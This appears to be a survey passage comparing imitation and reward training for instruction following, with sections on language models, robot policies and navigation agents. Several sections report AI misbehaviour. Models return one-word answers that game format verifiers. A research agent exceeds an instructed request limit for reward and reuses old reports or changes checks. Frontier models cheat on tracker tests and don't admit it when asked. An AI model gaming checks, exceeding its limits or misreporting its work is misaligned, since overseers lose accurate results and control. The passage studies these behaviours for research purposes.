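Other recent rewards score the agent's individual actions. *VLN-R1* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has its model predict the next six actions and rewards it for each one that matches the recording, giving earlier actions more weight. The reward used by He and colleagues favors matching the actions of an oracle that knows the right way, and gives partial credit for ending up in a similar position. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) combines closeness to a recorded path with another model's judgment of whether the planner's output is consistent.

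Rewards for matching a recording do depend on the agent's route, since the recorded actions follow the instructed one. In the square example, the agent would earn nothing for its first move along the fourth side. But these rewards also have the same weakness as cloning. If nearly every recording turns left at a junction, an agent that always turns left there will collect nearly all of the reward, regardless of the instruction.

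## How reward-trained models pass the check but miss the request

Many instructions to a chatbot combine a request with conditions on the form of the answer, such as "explain how tides work, and don't use any word more than five times". A short program can count the words, but it can't easily check whether the answer explains tides. A reward based on that program doesn't measure whether the answer fulfills the request, much as some navigation rewards don't measure whether the agent followed the route.

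Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its training signal from verifiers like this one. For an answer y and conditions c₁ to cₙ, a common reward is the share of conditions met:

r(c, y) = (1/n) Σ vᵢ(cᵢ, y)

Each vᵢ is 1 if the answer meets condition cᵢ and 0 if it doesn't. The formula doesn't include the request, x, so an answer that ignores the request can still earn full reward.

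Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, give an example from the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro. When they gave it a request on its own, it wrote a proper explanation, which three other language models rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When they added the condition that the answer contain exactly five numbers, it returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The verifier gave that answer full marks because it met the condition, but the three models rated it 2.00 on average.

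An uninformative answer can even get a higher reward than a full one. Suppose a model asked to explain tides gets a reward of 1 for staying within the word limit and 0 otherwise. If its explanations stay within the limit 60% of the time, they average 0.6, while a one-word answer always gets 1. Reward training therefore makes the one-word answer more likely once the model has tried it.

### Answers before and after reward training

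DeepSeek's answer alone doesn't show which stage of its training was responsible. Yoon and colleagues also tested other leading models on IFBench, a benchmark that adds checkable conditions to requests. The models that met more conditions tended to give worse answers, although all of them answered well without the conditions. But those models differ in many ways besides their rewards, so the pattern may have other causes.

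The open Olmo 3 models allow a closer comparison because their developers released versions from before and after reward training. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues tested, the later version met more conditions but gave worse answers. The reward training also included other tasks, so Yoon and colleagues ran their own experiment with only this kind of instruction.

They used 95,373 prompts, each with one to five conditions, and five model configurations. Four were Qwen3 models with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, with and without written reasoning before the answer. The fifth was an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. These are the average results on IFBench, including those for CALIF, their proposed remedy:

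| Training | Condition score (out of 100) | Answer quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| RLVR | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

On prompts where the starting model had failed the check and the RLVR model passed, quality dropped by 2.05 points. Some loss of quality might be acceptable in exchange for meeting a difficult condition. But quality also dropped by 1.26 points on prompts where both models passed and there was nothing to gain on the check.

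One prompt asked the model to explain a Python function without repeating any word more than five times. The starting model's three-sentence explanation met the condition, and the judge gave it 7 out of 10. After RLVR, the model answered only "config", which also met the condition but scored 1.

GPT-5.6 Sol judged these comparisons and was instructed to consider depth and creativity. Some of the fall may therefore reflect a preference for longer answers, though that preference can't fully explain the fall when the answer is a single word.

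The starting models aren't a clean baseline for imitation. The Tülu 3 model had already gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The small Qwen3 models, according to their developers' technical report, had learned to match larger Qwen3 models, which is a form of imitation, though of models rather than people. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding this reward to models that have already had different kinds of post-training, and doesn't directly compare imitation with reward.

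### The term missing from the reward

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what the verifier leaves out:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | x, y) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the most probable answer is the one that maximises

log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x)

The first term concerns whether the answer meets the conditions, and the verifier approximates it. The second is how likely the answer would be if the request had no conditions. "Config" is an unlikely explanation of a function, but a reward based only on the first term doesn't penalise it.

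The reward here depends mostly on the added words and too little on whether the response is a sensible answer to the request. Robots that ignore their instructions have nearly the opposite problem, because they give too little weight to the words.

A natural way to estimate the missing term is to ask how well the starting model, π_ref, would have predicted the answer from the request alone:

ℓ(y) = (1/|y|) Σ log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

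ℓ is an average over the answer's tokens. For the smallest Qwen3 model without written reasoning, RLVR lowered the average ℓ from −1.50 to −5.91.

Trying to fix this with a bonus that grows with ℓ made the answers worse. Quality fell from 3.98 at the start to 1.91, compared with 2.16 under plain RLVR. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so the model learned to repeat itself, and its average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens. The bonus had become another target for reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

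CALIF, short for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following, rewards a range of values instead. Before reward training begins, the starting model answers each prompt once with the conditions and once without them. The values of ℓ for these two answers, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, normally set the lower and upper ends of the range. An answer then earns:

- r if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- r + 0.1 if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and the answer meets at least one condition
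- 0 if ℓ is above ℓ₁

Suppose ℓ₀ is −1.5 and ℓ₁ is −0.8. An empty answer with ℓ = −5 earns 1 and a full answer with ℓ = −1.2 earns 1.1, provided both meet every condition. A repetitive answer with ℓ = −0.3 earns nothing.

Yoon and colleagues tried bonuses from 0.001 to 1.0, and quality stayed close to the starting level with all of them. This is surprising for small bonuses, because an empty answer that always passes in this example would still earn more on average than a full answer that passes less than 91% of the time. One likely reason is that GRPO usually divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of scores in the group. When every attempt at a prompt passes, even a tiny bonus then decides which attempts become more likely.

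CALIF kept answer quality slightly above the starting level, but it raised the condition score by only 7.66 points, compared with 17.95 for RLVR. Some of RLVR's larger gain was of little use outside the verifier's tests. On three other benchmarks, whose written criteria also cover content, CALIF beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, and RLVR beat them in 14. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model also protected quality, but it removed almost all of the gain in conditions met.

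CALIF's standard for a reasonable answer comes entirely from the starting model. CALIF can preserve that model's understanding of requests, but if the model misinterprets a request even without conditions, CALIF has no signal to correct the error.

### Scoring the content too

A designer can also make the reward reflect the request by checking the answer's content. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with a lexical reward, which checks only words and formatting, by training Qwen2.5-7B on two datasets.

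The lexical reward came from the existing IFTrain dataset. An answer earned 1 if it met every condition and 1/256 otherwise. On held-out prompts, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. By the end, 38% of answers had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternative history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The model answered "China" and received the full reward.

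Most tasks in their own dataset, LIFT-Train, require a document that follows an outline, with conditions on particular sections. In an example about the ice hockey world championships, the history section must trace the tournament's origins, discuss its significance, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. Programs check the word count and the language, while a language model judges the content. Following the outline counts for only a tenth of the score, so a document with correct headings but nothing useful under them gets a very low score.

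With this reward, the median answer stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no answer under 30 words scored 0.8 or more. A request for a document calls for more text than many ordinary questions, so the lengths aren't directly comparable. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also trained on a version without outlines, in which the conditions applied to the whole answer, as in IFTrain. The answers didn't collapse there either. The datasets still covered different topics, but this control makes it much more likely that the content conditions prevented the collapse.

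The better reward didn't produce much broader improvement. The first two benchmarks below resemble the two training sets, while AdvancedIF uses criteria written by experts:

| Benchmark | Before training | Lexical reward | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |

With each reward, the model mainly learned to meet the kind of condition that reward measured. The lexical reward lowered the model's score on AdvancedIF, while LIFT-Train raised it slightly, by 0.9 points.

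The judge is also fairly lenient. When Goldstein and colleagues compared it with human annotators, it accepted 45 of the 78 answers that the annotators had rejected. A model could learn to write long passages that satisfy this judge without covering what the user asked for, and measuring answer length wouldn't reveal that.

### Checking the user's intent

*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to write a blog title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>". A verifier that looks for the brackets will accept a response that just copies "<<title>>" from the instruction, even though the user still has no title.

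The proposed remedy, IntentCheck, uses a language model to infer what the user wants and judge, yes or no, whether the answer provides it. An answer earns the reward only if it passes this check and all the others, which include formatting scripts and further judgments on things like style. An empty answer that meets the conditions should therefore earn nothing, whereas under CALIF it only misses a bonus.

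To measure the effect, Guo and colleagues wrote trap instructions to elicit known shortcuts. They then used scripts to detect copied placeholders, meaningless list entries, characters repeated to reach a required count, and copied section markers. The reward did not depend on the results, so training gave the models no incentive to evade the scripts.

IntentCheck reduced the rate of shortcuts on the traps from 14.53% to 7.60%. When training used formatting scripts alone, the rate reached as high as 65.74%. This problem would not have shown up on IFEval, a standard benchmark that tests checkable conditions, where a version trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% and the best model trained with it scored 87.43%.

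The traps cover only shortcuts that the researchers had thought of, so 7.60% isn't an estimate of how often the model would cheat on ordinary requests. The figure is good evidence that checking intent makes these shortcuts less common but doesn't eliminate them.

Guo and colleagues also tried imitation on the same instructions. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 64 answers to each one, then fine-tuned the model on the answers that passed. This didn't improve its IFEval score, which went from 72.64% to 72.09%, while reward training with IntentCheck raised the score to 83.73%.

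One reason may be that only about 40% of the instructions produced an answer for the model to copy. The model also wasn't imitating people, who might have shown it something new. Since IFEval checks only whether a response meets certain conditions, we can't tell from its scores which training method better preserved the model's attention to the request.

### Partial credit for agents

An agent that acts over many steps may rarely complete its whole task, so it learns little from a reward given only for success. Designers sometimes add smaller rewards for behaviour that matches parts of the instruction, which is called language reward shaping. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, studied a weakness of this method in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

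In one room of the game, five sentences direct the character down a ladder, across a rope, past a rolling skull, up to a key and back to a door. A learned reward model compares the agent's recent behaviour with these sentences and rewards it when they match. But an agent told to "cut down the tree" might cut something else, or do something else to the tree, and a reward model that outputs a continuous score will probably still give it some reward for the partial match.

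Huang and colleagues also wrote fixed rules that compared the agent's behaviour with known correct paths, so that they could separate this problem from other flaws in a learned model. All the agents in this table received rewards for winning and for reaching unfamiliar situations. The learning score is higher when an agent wins earlier and more often during training.

| Added language reward | Learning score | Runs that succeeded |
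|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Full matches only, in order | 0.608 | 100% |
| Half credit for partial matches, in order | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Partial matches allowed, in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Learned reward model | 0.069 | 16.7% |

When order didn't matter, the agent kept pursuing the reward for the last sentence, an instruction to walk left to the door. The door was near the start, but it was locked and the agent didn't have the key.

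Following the whole instruction still earned more than any partial match, so in theory the partial rewards did not change the best policy. But the agents often failed to find that policy because they kept pursuing the partial rewards instead.

Success in this study meant reaching the goal, whether or not the agent followed the instructions. The agent with no language reward found a shorter route by jumping off a ledge instead of using the ladder. A weaker agent that had no reward for exploring never succeeded without language rewards, but it succeeded in every run when only full matches earned credit. The results suggest that partial credit can be harmful in a hard exploration task, but they don't show that rewarding language is generally harmful.

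### When breaking the instruction earns more

A reward that accurately measures useful work can still train an agent to disobey instructions. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a language-model agent, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks where it would inevitably disobey if it pursued reward well enough. In one task, the agent had to complete computing jobs, partly by sending requests to an outside service. Its instructions limited the number of requests, but nothing enforced the limit, and extra requests let the agent complete more useful work.

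Shen checked two properties of each task. The agent could meet the basic goal without breaking the limit, and the best reward available within the limit was lower than the reward available for breaking it:

max R(τ), τ within the limit < max R(τ), τ beyond the limit

Here τ is everything the agent does in an episode. The task reward function did not depend on the limit in the instructions, so it gave the agent no incentive to follow that limit.

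Shen compared this reward with a version that subtracted 1 if the agent broke the limit at any point. The penalty has to be larger than the most the agent can gain by disobeying, or breaking the limit remains the best strategy. The first four rows below come from tasks with a tight limit, and the last from the same tasks with a looser one.

| Result | Before training | Task reward | Task reward with penalty |
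|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Broke it and earned more than any permitted strategy could | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Completed the task within the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done, tight limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, looser limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The agent trained on the task reward did the most work under both limits, and under the looser limit that work was generally permitted. A developer who measured only the amount of work would conclude that this agent was the best.

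The paired limits also make this a counterfactual test of the instruction, since the job and the task reward stayed the same. The agent trained with the penalty kept to the tight limit in most attempts. When the instructions allowed more requests, it used some of the extra allowance, without exceeding it, in 93.8% of attempts, so it had not simply learned to avoid the outside service. This is some of the clearest evidence that reward training can make an agent follow an instruction as the speaker meant it, if the reward depends on the relevant words.

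In another task, the agent had to repair software and publish evidence that the repair worked. The reward depended on the published report, and the agent could reuse an old report or change the checks. Training on that reward raised the reported score almost to its maximum, but the agent did less actual repair. This is reward hacking in the usual sense, whereas the agent with the outside service did real work without permission.

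Making conflicts between the reward and the limit less common delayed the problem but didn't prevent it. Shen trained agents on mixtures of tasks with and without such a conflict. At the same stage of training on the outside-service task, agents broke the limit and gained reward by doing so in 18.8% of attempts if a quarter of their training tasks had a conflict, and in 81.3% if all of them did. With further training, the first group's rate rose to 97.9%.

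The penalty was also less effective when Shen added it to the training of an agent that had already learned to break limits. Violations became less common but didn't disappear. But what agents learned from the penalty carried over to some new kinds of rule. In tasks where the evidence required for publication changed during the work, the agent trained with the penalty finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained on the task reward alone. Both agents completed all the work.

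Shen designed tasks that rewarded disobedience, so the violation rates don't show how common disobedience is after ordinary training. The experiments also used one small model, which broke the limit in over a quarter of attempts before this training, and they included no imitation-trained agent for comparison.

### How often current models cheat

Current models differ greatly in how often they take such shortcuts. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes 25 scenarios for measuring reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates:

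| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan attributes much of this behaviour to training that rewards a model for passing a check, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. But the tracker compares finished products, which differ in size, data and safety training as well as in their rewards, so the table can't show whether more imitation or a better reward would have lowered any of these rates.

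The rates also depend on the test. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 11% and Grok has a rate of 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The gap between the two developers' models is large on both tests, but neither test shows how likely a model is to cheat in general.

The UK's AI Security Institute found attempts to cheat in every leading model it tested on cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute concluded that capability alone doesn't explain the cheating, and that the details of training, including training meant to make models behave well, substantially affect it. This fits the smaller experiments, in which changing the reward changed how often the same starting model took shortcuts.

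Asking an agent what it did is an unreliable way to find out. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said the instructions allowed what they had done, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding.

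## Robots and navigation agents trained both ways

Liu and colleagues compared the two signals directly in simulation. They trained one copy of OpenVLA, an open VLA built on a seven-billion-parameter language model, by imitation and another by reward, then gave both the same tests. In each training episode, a robot arm had to put an object on a yellow plate. The episodes drew on 16 objects and 16 table surfaces, and the positions of the object and the plate varied.

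A motion planner produced up to 64,000 demonstrations for the imitation-trained copy. Success levelled off at about 16,000, so Liu and colleagues used the copy trained on that many as their baseline. After its short warm start, the reward-trained copy learned grasping and placing through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. After about 400,000 steps of this training, it overtook the imitation-trained copy on unfamiliar objects and tables, and it ended up 42.6% better on them.

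Liu and colleagues describe the two copies as comparable under training conditions, but in their detailed results the reward-trained robot succeeded 93.8% of the time under those conditions and the imitation-trained robot 78.1%. The reward-trained robot's lead on harder tests may partly reflect this existing gap.

### When a second object makes the words matter

During training, the table held one object and one plate. The instruction named both, but a robot could succeed without reading it. The reward depended on grasping the correct object, but there was no other object to grasp. As a result, neither imitation nor reward did much to teach the robot to use the instruction.

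Some of the tests added a second object or a second receptacle, so that only the instruction identified the right one. Each of these tests has a counterpart with a single item, and comparing the two gives a rough measure of how much each robot loses when it has to read:

| Items on the table | Imitation-trained | Reward-trained | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One familiar object | 78.1% | 93.8% | 15.7 |
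| Two familiar objects | 61.5% | 75.0% | 13.5 |
| One unfamiliar object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 26.1 |
| Two unfamiliar objects | 29.7% | 57.8% | 28.1 |
| One unfamiliar receptacle | 61.5% | 75.0% | 13.5 |
| Two unfamiliar receptacles | 45.8% | 59.9% | 14.1 |

The reward-trained robot did better in every row, but its lead changed by about two points at most when the second item appeared, which is well within the variation between training runs. Having to read lowered both robots' scores by about the same amount. If reward training had made the robot better at reading, its lead should have grown.

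The grasp rates support this. With one familiar object, the imitation-trained robot grasped it in 92.2% of trials and the reward-trained robot in 97.4%. With two objects, they grasped the named one in 79.7% and 82.3% of trials, respectively. Random choice would have yielded roughly half, so both robots were using the name. Fine-tuning hardly rewarded this ability in either copy, so it probably came from OpenVLA's pretraining.

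With two unfamiliar objects, the imitation-trained robot grasped the right one in 65.6% of trials and the reward-trained robot in 75.0%, so they may differ slightly in how well they choose. But most of the gap in success came after the grasp. Once they had grasped the right object, the imitation-trained robot finished the task about 45% of the time and the reward-trained robot about 77%.

Liu and colleagues also tried 16 new ways of wording the instruction, with one object and one plate on the table. The imitation-trained robot's success rate fell by 10.9 points, to 67.2%, and the reward-trained robot's fell by 4.7 points, to 89.1%. Reward training made the robot less sensitive to new wording, but because the test changed only the wording, it can't show whether the robot understood the new instructions or ignored them.

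The researchers explain the difference mostly in terms of grasping, and suggest that trial and error taught the robot a way of grasping that depends less on the type of object. The largest gaps fit this explanation because they came from tests that didn't make the language harder. When the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, the imitation-trained robot succeeded 33.9% of the time and the reward-trained robot 79.7%. When the object jumped to a new place during the task, the rates were 28.6% and 74.5%. The planner's demonstrations never included such a jump, so the imitation-trained robot had no example of how to recover from one.

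The planner may also have made imitation look worse than it is. Its recordings contained so many near-motionless steps that robots trained on them often got stuck, and Liu and colleagues had to discard about a third of the actions. A person steering the arm would have produced more varied movements and perhaps some recoveries from mistakes. The study used no human demonstrations, so it can't test the argument from human understanding, and it covers only one type of task, in simulation.

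### What robots still know after fine-tuning

A robot can't follow an instruction if it no longer connects the words with what it sees. Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) tested this connection in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* with questions that a robot answers by moving a cube onto one of two pictures, such as "Put the cube on the picture of sheep." The 1,720 questions cover 12 categories, and each appears twice with the pictures swapped, so that favoring one side doesn't help.

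Kachaev and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA by imitation and by reward on a small pick-and-place dataset unrelated to the questions. The last row averages all 12 categories.

| Category | Before fine-tuning | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 89% | 82% | 88% |
| Shape | 64% | 53% | 61% |
| Reading a clock | 49% | 37% | 48% |
| Celebrities | 50% | 42% | 47% |
| Animals and plants | 52% | 45% | 52% |
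| Average | 53% | 47% | 52% |

Neither kind of training consistently raised scores. Imitation lowered the score in 11 of the 12 categories and left the other unchanged, while reward training left most scores within three points of where they started. This suggests that reward training changes a model less, at least with these two recipes.

It is less clear that imitation made the robot forget anything. The 37% score on clocks is too far below the 50% expected from guessing for lost knowledge alone to explain it. The imitation-trained robot may have become clumsier at placing the cube, since a cube that misses both pictures counts as a wrong answer, or it may have favoured the wrong picture for some other reason.

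Fine-tuning also had little knowledge left to remove, since OpenVLA's performance was already indistinguishable from chance in every category except colour and shape. Prismatic, the vision-and-language model that OpenVLA was built from, picked the right picture 96% of the time for clocks and 99% for celebrities when it could answer in text. Answering in text is easier than moving a cube, but a difference that large suggests that most of the loss happened when OpenVLA first learned from robot demonstrations.

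That earlier stage was also imitation, but its data may matter more than its objective. Magma, a robot model trained on both robot data and ordinary image-and-text tasks, scored 77% on clocks and 94% on celebrities. Kachaev and colleagues found the same tendency in other models trained on mixed data, although those models also differ in many other ways.

### Attention to words and to images

Reward training can also change how a model divides its attention between the words and the picture. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small vision-and-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, in four simulated settings. The model had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, combine two cards to make 12, push boxes onto targets, or find objects in a house. Some copies learned by GRPO and others from 2,400 demonstrations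 per setting, generated by simple programs.

Zhang and colleagues then asked the models basic questions about pictures from these settings, such as how many holes a lake had. Reward training raised accuracy by up to about 11 percentage points. Imitation training did not improve it, even though both kinds of training used pictures from the same settings.

The gain seems to have come from the model learning to make better use of visual information it already had. In the frozen-lake setting, the accuracy of a probe on the image-processing part of the network stayed between 65.6% and 68.9% throughout reward training, while the accuracy of a probe halfway through the language part rose from 80.6% to as much as 93.3%.

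Over the same period, attention shifted slightly from text to images. Before training, the average text token received 2.70 times as much attention as the average token overall, and the average image token 0.34 times as much. After training, the figures were 2.66 and 0.36. To test whether such a shift could affect accuracy, Zhang and colleagues forced the untrained model to attend more to images in its later layers. Its accuracy on the frozen lake rose from 28.9% to 33.9%. Forcing it to attend more to text lowered accuracy to 23.3%. The effect was smaller in the other settings, but the intervention is better evidence that the shift could affect accuracy than the attention weights alone.

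A shift of attention away from text isn't clearly good for an agent that has to follow instructions. In three of the four settings the task never changes, so the model doesn't need to keep checking the prompt. Attending less to it is harmless there, and the shortcut argument would predict this for any training signal. The same habit could cause errors in a robot that must choose between a mug and a bowl. Zhang and colleagues didn't test changed instructions, and they tracked attention only during reward training, so their results don't show whether imitation has a similar effect.

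### Navigation before and after a reward stage

Qi and colleagues tested their navigation model VLN-R1 before and after reward training. They first fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2-VL, a vision-and-language model, on 1.8 million samples from recorded routes. They then applied GRPO to 20,000 samples, rewarding matches with the next six recorded actions. In unfamiliar buildings, the larger model's success rate rose from 24.9% to 30.2% on R2R and from 19.5% to 22.3% on RxR.

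Most of this gain comes from how the reward was designed. When Qi and colleagues gave all six actions equal weight, success on R2R was 25.0%, almost exactly what imitation had achieved. A stricter reward for exact matches gave 23.8%. Success reached 30.2% only when the reward gave the most weight to the nearest actions. They didn't try this weighting in imitation training, although it would be easy to apply there, so the improvement may come more from the weighting than from reinforcement learning.

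A second result favors reward training but doesn't isolate its effect. Qi and colleagues took the larger model after imitation on R2R alone, when its success rate on RxR was 14.9%, and gave it reward training on 10,000 RxR samples. Its success rate rose to 22.7%, compared with 19.5% for a version trained by imitation on all the data, including 1.2 million RxR samples. No control continued imitation on the same 10,000 samples, so the gain could come from a short final stage of training on RxR routes, whether by reward or imitation.

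Qi and colleagues report how often the agent arrived, how often it passed near the destination, how far away it stopped and how long its path was, but none of these scores measures whether it followed the route it was given. On R2R, the larger model's average path shrank from 15.0 to 10.0 metres, which could reflect closer attention to the instruction or just less wandering. Even on RxR, which has indirect routes, they didn't use a path-matching score such as nDTW. They also never changed an instruction while keeping the scene the same. Given Uni-NaVid's results at the forks, higher arrival rates are weak evidence that an agent follows instructions more faithfully.

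### Changed requests after imitation and after reward

A decisive experiment would use training scenes that allow several tasks, train one copy of a model by imitation and another by trial and error, and then change only the request. The LIBERO-CF benchmark would suit this, but Fang and colleagues used it to compare imitation-trained policies with each other. The closest existing studies each differ from this design.

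*AgenticRoboRL* (2026) tests one model after each stage of its training. The model, a nine-billion-parameter planner, first imitated a larger model and then received reward training. The test comprised 800 LIBERO-PRO episodes. In half of them objects had traded places, and in the other half the instruction named a different target. The planner succeeded in 18.1% of episodes before this training, 65.1% after imitation and 71.0% after reward training.

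The last step improved the model overall, but not on every episode. The final model solved 121 episodes that the imitation-trained version had failed, but failed 74 that the earlier version had solved. The totals combine episodes with moved objects and episodes with changed requests, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from handling the requests better. Imitation also came first, when the model had the most left to learn, so the sizes of the two gains aren't a fair way to compare the two training signals.

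Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026), in *CounterAlign*, kept more of the experiment fixed. They trained the same policy, π0.5, on the same LIBERO demonstrations, either by cloning or by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings without any new practice. Successful recordings contain no failures to penalise, so Kondoh and colleagues made some. They paired a recorded movement with an instruction from a different recording, or an instruction with a different movement, and trained a network to recognise the mismatch. A second network learned to distinguish recorded movements from the policy's own, much like the learned reward in DeepMind's playroom. The reward combines the two:

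r = (1 − w) log D_policy + w log D_match

D_match is high when the movement suits the instruction, D_policy is high when the movement looks like a recorded one, and w sets the balance between them. This reward depends on the instruction by design, whereas in Liu and colleagues' training scenes a robot could earn the same reward without reading the instruction.

The policy then learns from the original recordings again, but each step's imitation loss is multiplied by

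exp(β(Q − V))

Q estimates the total reward that follows from the recorded movement, V estimates what is typical in that situation, and β sets how strongly the difference between them counts. If β(Q − V) is 1, the step counts about 2.7 times as much as an average one. This could make the choice of object count more than in ordinary cloning. In the examples Kondoh and colleagues plotted, the weights were lower at the beginning and end of a recording, when the movement had less to do with the instruction.

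They tested each version on LIBERO-PRO, with 100 trials per condition. These are averages over its four suites:

| Training | Reworded instruction | Moved objects | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 94.5% | 26.8% | 24.8% |
| Offline reinforcement learning, no mismatched pairs | 96.5% | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| Offline reinforcement learning with mismatched pairs | 96.8% | 40.8% | 41.0% |

All three versions did well with reworded instructions, but they differed when the robot had to do something new. On those tasks, the full method scored about 16 points higher than cloning. Offline reinforcement learning without the mismatched pairs accounted for about 6 of those points, though chance could explain some of that gain. The other 10 came from adding the pairs, which trained the reward to match movements to words.

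This is the best evidence from robots that a reward can make a policy follow its instructions more closely than cloning does on the same data. The robot never practised, so the result is not evidence for trial and error. The method is closer to cloning with better-chosen weights. The full version still failed most of the changed tasks.

Scores from this benchmark also vary between research groups. Xu and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded less than 1% of the time when the instruction named a different object, compared with Kondoh and colleagues' 24.8%. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) got about 26% for π0.5 after correcting how the benchmark delivers instructions to the robot. Comparisons are therefore safer within one study than between studies.

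In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction calls for a different movement, because the scene is mirrored or its objects have shifted. They also added a training step that always presents the two versions as a pair. Together, these changes raised π0.5's average success from 36% to 59% with moved objects and from 21% to 28% with changed tasks. Much of the advantage remained after standard reinforcement learning, so practice with a reward did not make up for the alternatives missing from the original demonstrations.

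The extra demonstrations had the same limit. Every instruction in one LIBERO suite involves picking up a bowl, and the extra demonstrations changed where objects were placed but not which object the robot had to pick up. When Chen and colleagues named a different object, robots trained with and without the extra demonstrations still picked up the bowl. A reward for moving the bowl would not correct that habit either.

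## Language models trained both ways and given new rules

A language model usually gets its rules from the prompt, so an experimenter can change a rule by editing one sentence, without changing the rest of the task. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used this to compare imitation training with reward training. Its title became a popular summary of the difference. Later researchers have disputed that summary, mostly by looking more closely at the imitation data.

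### A card game and a walk through a city

In Chu and colleagues' card game, GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards and must write an equation that equals 24, using each card's value exactly once. During training, the prompt stated that jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the tests, the prompt changed these values to 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contained at least one of these face cards.

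The second task, V-IRL, uses street views of real cities. The model follows directions such as "turn left to face east". During training, it had to answer with a compass direction, here "east". In the tests, the prompt allowed only left, right, slightly left and slightly right. The directions often contain both kinds of word, so following the new rule largely means copying a different word from the same sentence.

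Chu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on correct answers, then trained the resulting model further with either more imitation or rewards, using equal amounts of computation. When they skipped the first stage and used only rewards on the card game, no run improved, because the original model gave long, rambling answers that the verifier couldn't use. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the first stage helps mainly when the original model is weak.

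The table shows the share of hands solved in the card game and the share of correct steps in navigation, both under the new rules.

| Task | Starting model | More imitation | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Most of the gap comes from accuracy lost during further imitation training. In text navigation, the starting model chose correctly 80.8% of the time under a rule that wasn't used in fine-tuning. Reward training raised this by 11 points, while more imitation training cut it to 1.3%. In one failure, the model was told to turn right to face northwest and answered "northwest", which the prompt didn't allow. The 1.3% may exaggerate the damage, because an episode ends when the model can't get a step right, and the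 examples in the paper all begin with a turn. The model may therefore never reach the forward moves, which are the same under both rules.

The stated rule also stayed the same throughout reward training, so the model earned no extra reward for reading it. Reward training therefore seems to have preserved an ability the model already had. When Chu and colleagues began reward training with a model that had been through too much imitation training and scored below 1% accuracy under the new rule, the ability didn't come back.

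The comparison also favoured reward training because the test allowed repeated attempts, which only the reward-trained model had practised. In training, it could try each hand up to five times and got feedback after every failure, while the imitation examples were single questions with single answers. In the test, one success was enough. The practice mattered, since reward training raised success under the new card rule by only 0.48 points with one attempt per hand, but by 5.99 points with ten.

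Chu and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning on transcripts that included mistakes and feedback. Success under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that the cause was supervised fine-tuning itself, not its data. But the face cards apparently had the same value throughout these transcripts, even though the attempts varied.

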